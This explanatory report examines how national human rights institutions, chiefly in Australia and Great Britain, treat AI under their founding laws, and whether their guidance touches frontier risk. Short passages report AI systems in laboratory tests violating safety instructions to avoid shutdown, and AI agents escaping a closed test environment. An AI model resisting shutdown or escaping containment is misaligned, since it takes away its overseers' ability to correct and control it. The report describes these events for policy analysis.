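# National human rights institutions' guidance on AI, and how far it addresses frontier risk

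## What national human rights institutions are, and what counts as engaging with frontier risk

A national human rights institution (NHRI) is a public body that a state sets up, by statute or in its constitution, to promote and protect human rights independently of the government. Some are called commissions, and others are ombudsmen or institutes. They investigate abuses, advise ministers and parliaments, and report to the United Nations on how their own country treats people. In the past decade many of them have taken up artificial intelligence (AI), writing mostly about discriminatory hiring software, facial recognition in the street, the personal data such systems use, and what people can do when a computer has contributed to a decision about them.

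AI researchers, developers and governments have been debating a different set of dangers, those posed by the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. People might use such a model to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon, or the model might act against its operators' intentions in a way that nobody can reliably stop. "Frontier risk" refers to both dangers. It is not clear whether the rights bodies have addressed frontier risk, or whether it falls within their remit.

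### How an NHRI differs from its neighbours

If a screening program rejected a woman's job application, an equality body, which is a public body that applies anti-discrimination law, would ask whether the program had treated her worse because she is a woman. A data protection authority would ask whether the employer had handled her personal data lawfully, and in the European Union it could fine an employer that had not. If she brought a claim, a court would decide it with a judgment that binds both sides. A non-governmental group, being private, could choose whether to campaign on her behalf. An NHRI might also hear her complaint, but it would more typically study automated hiring across the country and tell parliament which law to change, advice that parliament could ignore. Because NHRIs persuade far more often than they compel, publications are a large part of their work.

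These categories overlap in practice. Great Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission is both an NHRI and an equality body. Some European institutions have also taken on wider mandates, in areas including child rights, equality and AI, according to the *2025 Update on National Human Rights Institutions accreditation status and mandates* (2025). In this notice, Luxembourg's NHRI, the CCDH, summarises a survey by the EU's fundamental rights agency.

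### Accreditation

A government can call any office a human rights commission, even one it controls. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), a membership body based in Geneva, acts as a check on this. It works with four regional networks, including ENNHRI in Europe and the Asia Pacific Forum (APF). European equality bodies have their own network, Equinet.

GANHRI measures each applicant against the Paris Principles, the UN's 1993 standard for the mandate, independence and powers of national human rights institutions. The United Nations' *Activities of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions* (2024) describes the peer-review procedure. Four institutions, one from each region, sit on a Sub-Committee on Accreditation, and the UN human rights office prepares the files as its secretariat. Institutions that fully comply with the Principles receive A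 status, and those that partially comply receive B status. The Sub-Committee reviews institutions with A status every five years. Between reviews, it can open a special review if an institution's circumstances change. It can also defer a decision while it waits for information or a new law. Before downgrading an institution, it must allow the institution up to a year to provide evidence in its defence.

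Institutions with A status have wider rights to take part in the UN's human rights meetings. Those with B status may attend GANHRI's own meetings but cannot vote or hold office there, as the Asia Pacific Forum explains. The reviewers also act against large countries. In March 2025 they recommended moving India's commission from A to B because they doubted it could function independently. The commission challenged the recommendation, but GANHRI's Bureau, which manages the alliance, rejected the challenge. *India* (2026), by a group of human rights organisations, recounts the dispute.

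GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 institutions with A status and 27 with B status as of 20 November 2024. For 2025, GANHRI gives a total of 119. Fewer than half of the world's states had an A-status institution in mid-2024, although the United Kingdom had three.

Asia Pacific Forum's *Asia Pacific NHRIs reviewed at latest SCA session* (2025) lists the accreditation criteria as independence, transparency, effectiveness and cooperation with civil society. A status is therefore a reason to trust that a commission's report on AI is its own work and not the government's. It is not evidence of the report's technical quality, because the criteria don't test what an institution knows about AI.

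### What they publish

Rights bodies write about AI in five main forms, and the form limits what a text is likely to contain.

An inquiry report makes recommendations on a subject the commission has chosen, after it has heard evidence for months or years. Guidance explains to employers, officials or other rights bodies how to do something under existing rules. In autumn 2026, for example, UNESCO and GANHRI launched a brief on how NHRIs can use their existing tools to monitor the digital environment in their country. A submission answers a parliamentary committee or a ministry, which has usually set the questions. An assessment tool is a list of questions for a developer or an official to work through, ideally before anyone uses the system. A joint statement is signed by several institutions and tends to be short, because all of them have to agree to every line.

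So readers can infer very little from a topic's absence in a two-page joint statement, but more from its absence in a long inquiry whose commissioners chose the scope themselves.

### General-purpose models, catastrophic misuse and loss of control

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. The models behind chatbots are familiar examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 among its examples from 2025. "Foundation model" means nearly the same thing. Task-specific AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task, such as ranking job applications.

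Medicine illustrates the difference between task-specific tools and general-purpose models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly established in 2025, notes that general-purpose AI saves hospitals time on paperwork and that roughly one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. People therefore use the same systems for filling in forms and for questions close to diagnosis. A regulator can examine a task-specific tool where it is used, but a general-purpose model has no single place of use. The panel also notes that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models. Neither country has an NHRI with A or B status, so most rights bodies that write about these models are writing about technology developed abroad.

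Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI by people to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or by attacking infrastructure. Fraud, fake intimate images and election deepfakes are also misuse, and grave for their victims, but they fall below this threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because the companies' own testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would give such help, and the United Nations panel lists the true extent of this danger among the things scientists do not yet understand well. The panel has firmer evidence on hacking. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two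 malformed packets. Developers have kept models with such abilities from general release and given access to selected organisations.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. They judged, based on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. Experts still disagree about whether it will ever happen, with some considering it implausible and others considering human extinction a plausible outcome.

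The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that AI systems in laboratory settings had violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company paused training again in September after its agents escaped from a closed test environment. This was a failure of containment, which is one of the steps towards loss of control, but it was not loss of control in the strict sense because OpenAI could still halt the training.

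The panel's report covers privacy, discrimination and remedies in the same volume as loss of control, so one group can address both. But its chapters on human rights deal with surveillance, bias, manipulation, children and access to justice, while loss of control comes up in the chapters on AI agents and security. The report doesn't connect a runaway system to human rights such as the right to life.

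### Three questions and four grades

A reader can grade any document from a rights body on how far it addresses three topics: general-purpose models, catastrophic misuse, and loss of control. Each topic gets one of four grades. The examples below are invented, and all concern catastrophic misuse.

| Grade | What earns it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing in the text bears on the matter | "Employers should test recruitment software for bias every year." |
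| Mentions | The authors name it and move on | "AI also raises concerns about weapons, which lie outside this guidance." |
| Analyses | The authors explain how the harm could arise or which rights it would affect | "A model that coaches an untrained person through making a pathogen puts the right to life at risk far from where anyone deployed it." |
| Recommends | The authors ask somebody to do something specific about it | "Parliament should forbid the release of a model until its developer has tested whether it helps people to make biological weapons." |

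The three answers are independent. A commission that published detailed recommendations on chatbots, but only about privacy and bias, would get the top grade on the first question and "silent" on the other two. A general call for "human rights impact assessments of all AI" does not count as a recommendation on catastrophic misuse unless the document links it to that harm. The scale is crude in that it ranks a single unexplained demand above ten pages of careful analysis, so each grade needs a sentence or two of description beside it. Some texts do not fit the scale well. A statement on autonomous weapons, for example, concerns mass harm and human control but is mostly about armies, so it is better to describe it than to force a grade on it.

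A document published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 could hardly have discussed chatbots as a mass product. Its date is a weaker excuse for omitting loss of control. Bengio and colleagues trace that worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, so a commission writing in 2020 could have known of it, even if few people in government took it seriously then.

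A human rights institution may omit biological weapons from its guidance because of its scope or mandate, without having dismissed the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy in its 2025 edition, but for 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to frontier risks and left bias and privacy to others, including the UN panel. That does not mean they consider discrimination harmless. The UN panel leaves out military AI because the resolution that created it forbids the subject.

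Judging whether a passage addresses frontier risk requires reading it, because terms vary too much in meaning for a keyword search to be enough. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean the effects of widespread use on society, such as lost jobs, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the company's own two safety frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. A search could also miss a commission's description of loss of control if it doesn't use that phrase, and refers perhaps to "systems that no longer answer to the people responsible for them". It is at least as likely to return irrelevant passages, because in writing on human rights, "human control" and "human oversight" usually mean that an official checks a decision before it takes effect, which has little to do with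 a model that resists being switched off.

Many NHRIs publish in languages other than English, and a translator's choice of words can change a text's grade from "mentions" to "analyses". Readers should therefore know when a grade depends on a translation. A document gets a grade only if someone has opened it, and reading a summary is not enough. For example, GANHRI (2026) summarises its spring 2026 annual conference, on human rights in the digital space, in one paragraph that lists surveillance, automated decisions and AI, and limits on free expression. The list does not include frontier risk, but participants may have discussed it when they talked about AI.

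## How founding laws decide which AI harms a commission can act on

The Paris Principles put almost no limit on what a human rights institution may take up. In this 1993 text, formally titled *Principles relating to the status of national institutions*, the UN General Assembly called for each institution to have "as broad a mandate as possible", set out in a constitution or statute, and to be able to advise government and parliament without a referral. The Asia Pacific Forum's *The legal mandate of national human rights institutions* recommends reading this mandate as widely as possible. These clauses don't exclude a danger because it is rare or because its victims can't yet be identified.

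In the same resolution, though, the UN General Assembly recognised each state's right to choose the framework that suits it. A parliament can therefore let a commission speak about every human right while giving it power to enforce only a few. The Australian and British parliaments both did this. Their commissions may advise on all human rights, but outside equality law they cannot order anyone to change their conduct.

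### Australia

The Australian Human Rights Commission works under its founding law and four federal discrimination acts, covering race (1975), sex (1984), disability (1992) and age (2004). *Advancing human rights in Australia* (2025), its submission to a UN review of the country, begins by listing the laws that give the commission its functions. Australia has no national human rights act, so nobody can sue in a federal court simply because an agency or a company has breached a human right.

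The *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986* defines "human rights" by reference to international agreements, chiefly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant protects the right to life as well as privacy and fair trial, so the definition is broad enough to cover an engineered epidemic.

The Australian Human Rights Commission may inquire into any "act or practice" that may breach a human right, but the definition covers only acts done for the federal government, under a federal or Territory law, or in a Territory. "Territory" here excludes the Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory, which leaves mostly small islands. A federal agency's use of facial recognition is therefore covered, but a private company's release of a chatbot in Sydney or Canberra ordinarily isn't. For employment, Parliament widened the definition to include private employers,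 but only when the commission is looking at discrimination.

A human rights inquiry can begin because the minister asks for it, an aggrieved person complains, or the commission itself thinks it desirable. The commission can demand documents and question witnesses on oath, but it can only report to the minister and make recommendations, such as that an agency stop what it is doing or pay compensation. In any inquiry that touched on AI and national security, the commission would face two further limits. It may not inquire into the intelligence agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security. And if the Attorney-General certifies that releasing certain information would harm Australia's security, the commission cannot demand it.

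The commission has more power under discrimination law. An individual complaint can end in a court order. The commission can also inquire, without a complaint, into discrimination that affects a group of people and is "continuous, repetitive or forms a pattern". This power was new when PIAC, an Australian legal centre, published *Recent changes to federal discrimination powers and complaint processes* (2023). The wording fits recruitment software fairly well, because a flaw in a widely sold product recurs with every applicant. However, such an inquiry ends in recommendations. The commission's president can issue a notice telling an employer what to do, and ask a court to enforce it, only under the Sex Discrimination Act, which places a duty on employers to prevent sex discrimination.

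The advisory function has the fewest conditions. The commission may report to the minister "on its own initiative" about laws that Parliament should make "on matters relating to human rights". This function does not mention an "act or practice", so it covers dangers from a company in California as well as from a ministry. The minister must lay such a report before both houses of Parliament within 15 sitting days, but has no such obligation for a report on a human rights inquiry. The commission could use this function to propose mandatory safety tests for frontier models without a complainant, just as it needed none for its 2021 report on human rights and technology.

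Under its founding act, the commission may issue formal guidelines only about the kinds of conduct it can investigate, so in human rights matters they would mainly address the federal government.

### Great Britain

Before 2006 Britain had no statutory body for promoting human rights, according to the government's notes to the *Equality Act 2006*. That act created the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and gave it two sets of duties. The commission must "enforce" the Equality Act 2010, the country's main anti-discrimination law, but "encourage public authorities to comply" with the Human Rights Act 1998.

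The Human Rights Act binds only public bodies, while the Equality Act 2010 binds employers and service providers, including private ones. The commission may be able to act against a company that sells a biased recruitment service, but the Human Rights Act does not apply to a company that endangers life.

Under the *Equality Act 2006*, as in force in March 2024, the EHRC must suspect that someone has acted unlawfully before it can start enforcement. The commission investigates, gives the person at least 28 days to respond to its draft findings, and can then issue an "unlawful act notice", which must name the provision of the Equality Act 2010 that the person broke. The notice can require a plan to avoid repeating the breach. If the plan is inadequate or the person ignores it, the commission can go to court, and disobeying the court's order without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offence.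 The EHRC has used its investigative power to examine the Metropolitan Police's treatment of its own employees.

Since 2010 the commission has been able to use these powers without knowing of anyone affected by the unlawful act, and "making arrangements" to discriminate is enough. In principle it could act against biased recruitment software before the employer had rejected any applicants. It can also ask a court for an injunction against someone likely to break equality law.

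The commission has no equivalent enforcement powers for human rights. It can hold an inquiry into any matter related to its equality or human rights duties. The inquiry report may not state that an identifiable person broke equality law, but this does not stop the commission from reporting on human rights matters. However, it cannot follow a human rights finding with an unlawful act notice, because these notices are only for breaches of the Equality Act 2010. It can pay for a person's lawsuit if the claim relates to that Act, and must ordinarily stop paying if the claim no longer does. It can take part in judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, but the case would then be against a ministry, not a developer. It also lacks the powers that the EU's AI Act gives to rights bodies in member states.

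Under a little-noticed duty, the commission must from time to time identify changes in society that "are expected to occur" and bear on equality or human rights, and it must publish a report on progress every five years. Very capable AI might well qualify as such a change. The commission decides whether it does, and must consult before it settles the outcomes it will measure.

### The chair's testimony of 4 February 2026

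Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, explained its position to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights during the committee's inquiry into AI (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Officials from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gave evidence alongside her.

The committee's chair first asked which AI matters fell within each regulator's scope and which harms fell outside it. Stephenson named the rights to privacy and a fair trial, non-discrimination, and freedom of association and assembly. She did not mention the right to life, which the Human Rights Act also protects. Later, in reply to a question about age limits on AI applications, she added children's right to information and free expression, which she said had to be balanced against their right to protection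 from harm.

General-purpose models came up once in Stephenson's evidence. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI with pharmaceuticals, a large industry that does enormous good and can do great damage, and wondered why medicines have a dedicated regulator and AI does not. Stephenson replied that AI "is not one thing" but ranges from specific tools such as live facial recognition to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Grok. She did not say how such models might cause harm, so the remark is graded "mentions" on the four-grade scale.

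She then discussed funding and gave an example from the tax authority, HMRC. It had used AI to look for parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases they had not left permanently. The data missed the return of some who had come home across the Irish land border. This is typical of the harms she described, in which an authority used a flawed system and identifiable people lost something as a result.

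Chakrabarti also asked whether any of the three regulators had the power to approve or refuse a new AI product before its release. "We do not," Stephenson said, and the ICO's witness confirmed that his office had no veto either. None of the three had an approval process they could use to hold back a model, even if they all agreed it was dangerous.

On private companies, Stephenson distinguished between the Human Rights Act and the Equality Act, and said her commission had stronger enforcement powers under the Equality Act. She pointed out that other laws also protect rights against private actors, such as data protection law for privacy and Ofcom's rules for free expression. She did not expect the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United Kingdom had yet to ratify, to bring new regulatory powers.

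When a member raised bias, she said the commission had strong powers to gather evidence and could examine the data behind a system if its results looked discriminatory, but it lacked capacity. She cited a Home Office report on the facial recognition algorithm for the police national database, which had a false match rate of up to 9.9% for black women.

The government had set the commission's budget at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum for performing its statutory functions. The budget had not changed since, although the commission's witness expected a small cost-of-living increase in the coming financial year. She called the freeze "a 35% cut over the last 10 years", presumably after inflation. Meanwhile, the commission had taken on extra work such as gender pay gap reporting. The government had also promised to discuss future capacity with regulators before its spending review, but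 she said it had not done so with her commission. Ofcom's witness, by contrast, spoke of about 60 in-house experts in AI and machine learning. Computer Weekly headlined its 2026 report *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

Nobody asked Stephenson about frontier risk, and the transcript contains no question about biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or systems that escape human control. The closest was a question to Ofcom and the ICO about the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze said contact with the institute was useful because Ofcom had no powers over "that upstream layer", where companies build the models. He was also the only witness to say "frontier model", in a remark about the size and wealth of the companies. The last question to Stephenson was about her commission's use of AI to sort more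 than 50,000 responses to a consultation.

So the hearing is weaker evidence of what she thinks about frontier risk than of what a parliamentary human rights committee expects an equality regulator to know about. The three witnesses could have raised catastrophic misuse in answer to the opening question, which was about harms outside the regulators' reach, but none of them did.

### A complaint about a hiring tool

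Suppose a retailer in Melbourne screens job applications with software that marks down gaps in work history, and so rejects mothers far more often than other applicants. One of these mothers complains to the Australian commission. She has to describe the events in as much detail as she can, and it must be "reasonably arguable" that what happened was unlawful discrimination. This may be the hardest step, because she may not know that software scored her.

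The complaint goes to the commission's president, who can require the retailer to hand over relevant documents, perhaps including the scores. The president tries to settle the dispute, if necessary at a private conference that the retailer must attend, and should aim to finish within 12 months. The applicant might receive money or have her application reconsidered, and the retailer might agree to change the software.

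Someone has a duty to respond at every stage of the complaint. If there is no reasonable prospect of a settlement, the president must end the complaint, and the complainant then has 60 days to apply to a federal court. The judge can make a binding order that declares the retailer discriminated, tells it not to do so again, awards her damages, or requires it to employ her. The retailer ordinarily pays her legal costs if she wins, and she ordinarily doesn't have to pay the retailer's if she loses.

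In Britain she would go to an employment tribunal, possibly with funding from the EHRC. Parliament removed that commission's conciliation function in 2013. A case the commission funded, about access to work rather than hiring, shows how slow the tribunal route can be. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier in Oxfordshire, had worked for Uber Eats since 2019. The company's app checked couriers' selfies with facial recognition and, according to the Guernsey Press (2024), kept asking him for new ones although his appearance had not changed. The EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* describes how he lost access to the app and the work it provided.

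Manjang filed his claim in October 2021. Uber Eats tried to have it struck out, but the judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed the refusal in September 2023, according to Personnel Today. The parties settled in 2024, before a full hearing that was due to last 17 days. The sum is confidential. The company admitted no liability, according to the slides for an EHRC talk, *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*. Manjang got his work back, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

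Because the case settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the software discriminated. Stephenson told the committee that Manjang could not have afforded to sue without the commission's support. Her predecessor, Kishwer Falkner, said that he should never have had to bring a legal claim to understand the "opaque processes" that affected his work. The legal route worked for Manjang, but it took more than two years and required funding from a public body and a trade union.

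### The same path for a model that might aid a mass attack

Suppose an overseas developer releases a general-purpose model, and a biologist in Melbourne discovers that it will guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. She complains to the same commission, although as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to make one this way.

A discrimination complaint must come from "a person aggrieved" or somebody acting for one. The biologist has not been harmed and cannot name anyone who has. If the attack happened, there would be many victims, but a complaint would then be too late to prevent it.

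The complainant also has no protected ground to rely on, because a threat to everyone from a pathogen does not involve worse treatment based on race, sex, disability or age. An attack on one ethnic group would come closer, but the attacker would be the one discriminating. It is hard to see how a developer discriminates by releasing the same model to all its users.

The rejected applicant could point to a decision about herself, which the retailer could explain and a court could put right. But the developer's decision to release the model wasn't about the biologist or any other particular person, and neither the commission's founding act nor the discrimination acts entitle her to have it explained or reversed.

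The developer is also abroad, and Australian discrimination law has territorial limits. The *Age Discrimination Act 2004*, for example, has effect subject to "geographical and constitutional limitations". This may be less of an obstacle with the largest companies. Breeze told the British committee that big technology firms often have staff and investments in the country, which gives them a reason to cooperate, and that small, risky services with no such stake were harder to deal with. A small foreign company that offered a freely downloadable model would be one of these harder cases.

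The biologist might do better by alleging a breach of the right to life. The statute covers that right, but a private company's release of a model still isn't an "act" that the commission can inquire into, so she would have to complain about the federal government. Under the founding act, a failure to act also counts as an act, so she could argue that the government had failed to protect life by letting such models circulate unchecked. The wording doesn't make clear whether Parliament meant to include a failure to regulate, and the commission may decline any inquiry it considers unwarranted. If it agreed with her, it would send the minister a report with recommendations.

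The attempt would also fail in Britain, but for fewer reasons. The EHRC can investigate without a known victim and can ask a court to stop a breach before it happens. But the conduct must be unlawful under the Equality Act 2010, so the lack of a protected ground would be enough to defeat the attempt.

That difference suggests that the lack of a law against releasing a dangerous model, which these commissions could enforce, is a more basic obstacle than the lack of a victim. Legislators in both countries have let commissions act without a victim where they wanted early action, in Australia over the duty to prevent sex discrimination and in Britain across much of equality law. They could give these commissions power over the release of dangerous models too, or give the task to a different regulator, which seems likelier given the technical knowledge it would take.

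### What a commission can do without a complainant

Only some of a commission's functions depend on somebody coming forward. Others start when the commission decides that a subject deserves attention.

| Function | What has to exist first | Where it can lead | Could it cover a model that might aid a mass attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: discrimination complaint | An aggrieved person, or someone acting for them, and a protected ground | Settlement or court order | No |
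| Australia: systemic discrimination inquiry | Suspected discrimination against a group | Report and recommendations | No |
| Australia: human rights inquiry | Conduct by the federal government, under federal or Territory law, or in a Territory | Report and recommendations | Mainly the government's own part in it |
| Australia: advice on new laws | A matter relating to human rights | Report that the minister must table | Yes |
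| Britain: funding a lawsuit | A person with an Equality Act claim | Settlement or judgment | No |
| Britain: investigation | A suspected breach of equality law | Notice, action plan, court order | No |
| Britain: inquiry, research and advice | A link to equality or human rights | Published findings or advice to government | Yes |

In Australia and Britain, commissions cannot use the functions that lead to an order to address frontier risk, but they can use those that lead to a document, which ministers may ignore. A lack of legal authority to write about catastrophic misuse therefore cannot explain a commission's silence on it in either country. Other countries' statutes may be more restrictive.

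The law can still steer a commission away from frontier risk without forbidding work on it. In Australia, the commission's president must consider every discrimination complaint and try to finish it within a year, which commits staff time, whereas nobody can insist on a report about AI and biological weapons. Complaints also provide evidence. Manjang's case gave the EHRC a named company, a specific piece of software and a worker who could describe what it had done to him. No complainant can bring similar evidence about an attack that hasn't happened, so a commission would have to seek evidence of the risk from developers, the security services or outside scientists.

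The frozen British budget makes that kind of voluntary work even harder, but money is probably not the whole explanation, because Stephenson did not mention frontier models when she told the committee what her commission would do with more funding. She wanted to help other regulators understand equality and human rights, to look at AI in social security and criminal justice, and to find ways for assistive technology to benefit disabled people.

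## Australia: the 2021 Human Rights and Technology report and the submissions that followed

The Australian Human Rights Commission can advise on new laws without first receiving a complaint, and it began studying new technology early. It completed a three-year inquiry in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT appeared, and has drawn on the results in most of its writing about AI since. The *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) made 38 recommendations, most of them to the federal government.

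### The inquiry

Edward Santow, then the Human Rights Commissioner, led the work. The commission consulted on an issues paper, a white paper about AI governance and a discussion paper, and received more than 270 written submissions in all. It also held roundtables and interviewed experts. A reference group, which included the AI researcher Toby Walsh, met quarterly to advise on strategy and recommendations. The foreign affairs department, a law firm, the legal publisher LexisNexis and a Sydney university contributed expertise and some money.

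Google, Microsoft, banks, trade unions, disability organisations and civil liberties councils made submissions. So did Effective Altruism ANZ, part of a movement in which many people worry about extreme risks from AI. Farthing and colleagues cite its submission for the more conventional point that a new AI body should protect groups at particular risk, such as people with disability.

The commission confined the inquiry to two subjects: the use of AI in decisions, and access to digital communication technology for people with disability. It acknowledged that new technology raised other pressing human rights issues, and in a footnote gave the examples of social media's effect on democracy, lethal autonomous weapons and the future of work.

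### The AI-informed decision

Within AI, the commission narrowed its subject again, to what it called "AI-informed decision making". This means that somebody makes a decision or runs a decision-making process, AI materially assists, and the result has a legal or similarly significant effect for an individual. The commission took the wording about effects from the EU's data protection law. Losing access to a social security benefit is a legal effect, and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is a similarly significant one.

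Because the definition includes the process, the commission could object to a tool that uses race to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, whatever it predicts in a particular case. The requirement that AI be material excludes a decision that an official only types up in a word processor developed using AI. The third element excludes uses that affect nobody's rights, and the commission's example is computer games.

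Several respondents argued that the law should generally regulate decisions, not the technology used to make them. Farthing and colleagues agreed, so they did not want the term written into a statute. This makes sense for a bank, since refusing a woman a loan because of her sex is equally unfair whether a program or a clerk does it, and a rule about lending decisions doesn't go out of date when the software changes.

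The third element also excludes most frontier risks. A chatbot that guides an untrained person through producing a pathogen does not make a decision about anyone, and neither does a model that resists being switched off. No statute required the commission to set this limit. It probably focused on AI-informed decisions because lawyers already had remedies for bad decisions and needed only to extend them.

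### What the commission recommended

Under the commission's proposals, a federal agency that wanted to use software to decide who receives a benefit would first have to carry out a human rights impact assessment, including public consultation. It would have to tell each affected person that AI had materially contributed to the decision, and how to challenge it. Anyone entitled to reasons could also demand a technical explanation that an expert could check. If the agency could not generate reasons or a technical explanation, it should not use the software to make these decisions. An affected person could ask an independent tribunal to reconsider the decision on its merits.

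The proposals for companies were milder. A company would have to notify people when it used AI in significant decisions about them, but the government would only encourage it to assess the impact on human rights. The law would presume a company liable for its decisions, however it made them. If a company's technology prevented it from complying with a court order to produce information, the court could draw an adverse inference. Farthing and colleagues go further in their executive summary, calling for legislation to prohibit opaque "black box" AI in private decision-making, but none of the 38 numbered recommendations contains such a ban.

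The report's chapter on algorithmic discrimination contains only one recommendation, that the government fund the commission to write guidelines on complying with federal discrimination law. The commission later produced guidance for insurers with the Actuaries Institute, as iTnews' *AI safeguards needed to prevent discrimination* reported. The guidance covers the use of AI in pricing and underwriting.

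The commission's most forceful proposal concerned facial recognition. It called for federal, state and territory laws on biometric technology and, until those laws took effect, a moratorium on its use in decisions with significant effects on individuals or wherever the risk to human rights was high, as in policing. It cited high error rates, especially for certain racial groups, and the threat of mass surveillance. The commission was therefore willing to ask governments to halt some uses of a technology until laws regulated it, so a general dislike of precaution doesn't explain its silence on frontier models.

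Fifteen of the 38 recommendations concern access to technology for people with disability. They include a new legal standard for digital communication technology, cheaper broadband, and captions on all free-to-air television within five years. Television services would have had to provide at least 14 hours of audio-described programmes a week, rising later to 21. These proposals do not address frontier risk, but they show that AI was only part of the inquiry.

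### The AI Safety Commissioner

The best-known recommendation began in a white paper by the commission and the World Economic Forum, who asked whether Australia needed an organisation dedicated to promoting responsible innovation in AI. CFNHRI's *Commission partners with World Economic Forum on AI governance* (2019), a notice from the Commonwealth's network of human rights institutions, describes the white paper.

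Respondents liked the idea of a new body but disagreed about whether it should promote innovation or only protect people. Farthing and colleagues decided that it should not promote the economic benefits of AI, because many companies already had a commercial interest in doing so, while far fewer bodies concentrated on human rights and safety. They called the proposed office an AI Safety Commissioner and gave it four functions:

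- building the technical capacity of existing regulators
- monitoring and investigating developments in AI, especially where human rights were at particular risk
- giving policymakers independent expertise
- issuing guidance to government and companies on how to comply with the law and ethical requirements.

The office would be independent of government and would have to consider the effects of AI on vulnerable and marginalised people. It could investigate or audit AI systems in some circumstances, but it would not be a regulator. Some respondents wanted a stronger body, including the NSW Council for Civil Liberties, which proposed audits backed by the power to impose a ban or a fine. In a 2020 survey of 2,019 Australian adults that the report cites, 87.3% favoured a new regulatory body for AI.

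In 2021 the commission used "safety" to mean something close to consumer protection. An AI system was safe if people could rely on it to treat them lawfully and fairly. The commission's main example of why regulators needed help was a bank that used AI to decide who could have a loan, and the commission also pointed to criminal justice as an area where errors could seriously violate human rights. Since then, "AI safety" has come to suggest laboratories that test models for dangerous capabilities.

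The office's functions were broader than the illustrations, though. It was to monitor the development of AI as well as its use, and to advise on "the direction of advances in relevant areas of scientific discovery". Farthing and colleagues observed that much AI research took place in companies that limited what they disclosed, but they still wanted the office to keep up with it. If the government had set up the office in 2021, the office could have begun work on frontier models without a change to its mandate. It might not have done so, however, because its primary job was to help existing regulators, most of which deal with a particular sector or area of law.

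The case against a dedicated AI regulator has also weakened over time. Farthing and colleagues reasoned that AI was a cluster of technologies with almost limitless uses, so it was better to regulate each use in its context. That works when the harm arises in an organisation that is already supervised, such as a bank or a police force, but less well for a general-purpose model, which may be dangerous before any such organisation buys it.

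### What the report says about artificial general intelligence

In the section on terminology, Farthing and colleagues explain that they focused on "narrow AI", the sort that existed at the time or was foreseeable. They did not specifically consider "speculative new forms of AI" such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of tasks. A footnote describes AGI as largely theoretical and reports predictions that it might exist at some point between 2030 and 2100. It also equates AGI with the "technological singularity", a term that many writers reserve for runaway technological change.

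The footnote defines narrow AI as covering simple, specific tasks, such as searching the internet, and systems that solve problems in a specific domain. The other category is AI that performs sophisticated cognitive tasks with a breadth similar to that of humans. The models behind chatbots fit neither of the commission's categories well. They write essays, computer code and medical advice, which is too broad a range for the first, and in 2023 few people would have placed them in the second.

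Elsewhere in the report, the commission wanted the government's planned Digital Australia Strategy to cover "known, emerging, and unforeseen" technologies, including developments that its own inquiry had left out. But neither the executive summary nor the 38 recommendations mentions catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The foreword does warn of "dystopian threats", ranging from mass surveillance to the unaccountable exercise of power by governments and corporations.

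### Language models reach the submissions

In 2023 the government consulted on how to support responsible AI. One question was which potential risks Australia's existing regulatory approaches did not cover. Respondents could raise almost any risk in reply, including biological weapons. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence*, dated 26 July 2023, answers under ten headings: privacy, neurotechnology, the metaverse, chatbots, the environment, automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's output), disinformation, employment, algorithmic discrimination and disability.

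The commission adopted the government's definitions of large language models and multimodal foundation models, so it recognised them as a distinct kind of technology, but it discussed them mostly as a new source of familiar problems. On privacy, it complained that developers had revealed little about their training data and had probably not obtained permission to use much of it. On disinformation, it said a Russian "troll farm" had reportedly spent US$1.25 million a month on interfering in the 2016 American election, and predicted that language models would make such operations cheaper and faster. On the environment, it cited an estimate that training one model emitted as much carbon dioxide as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing.

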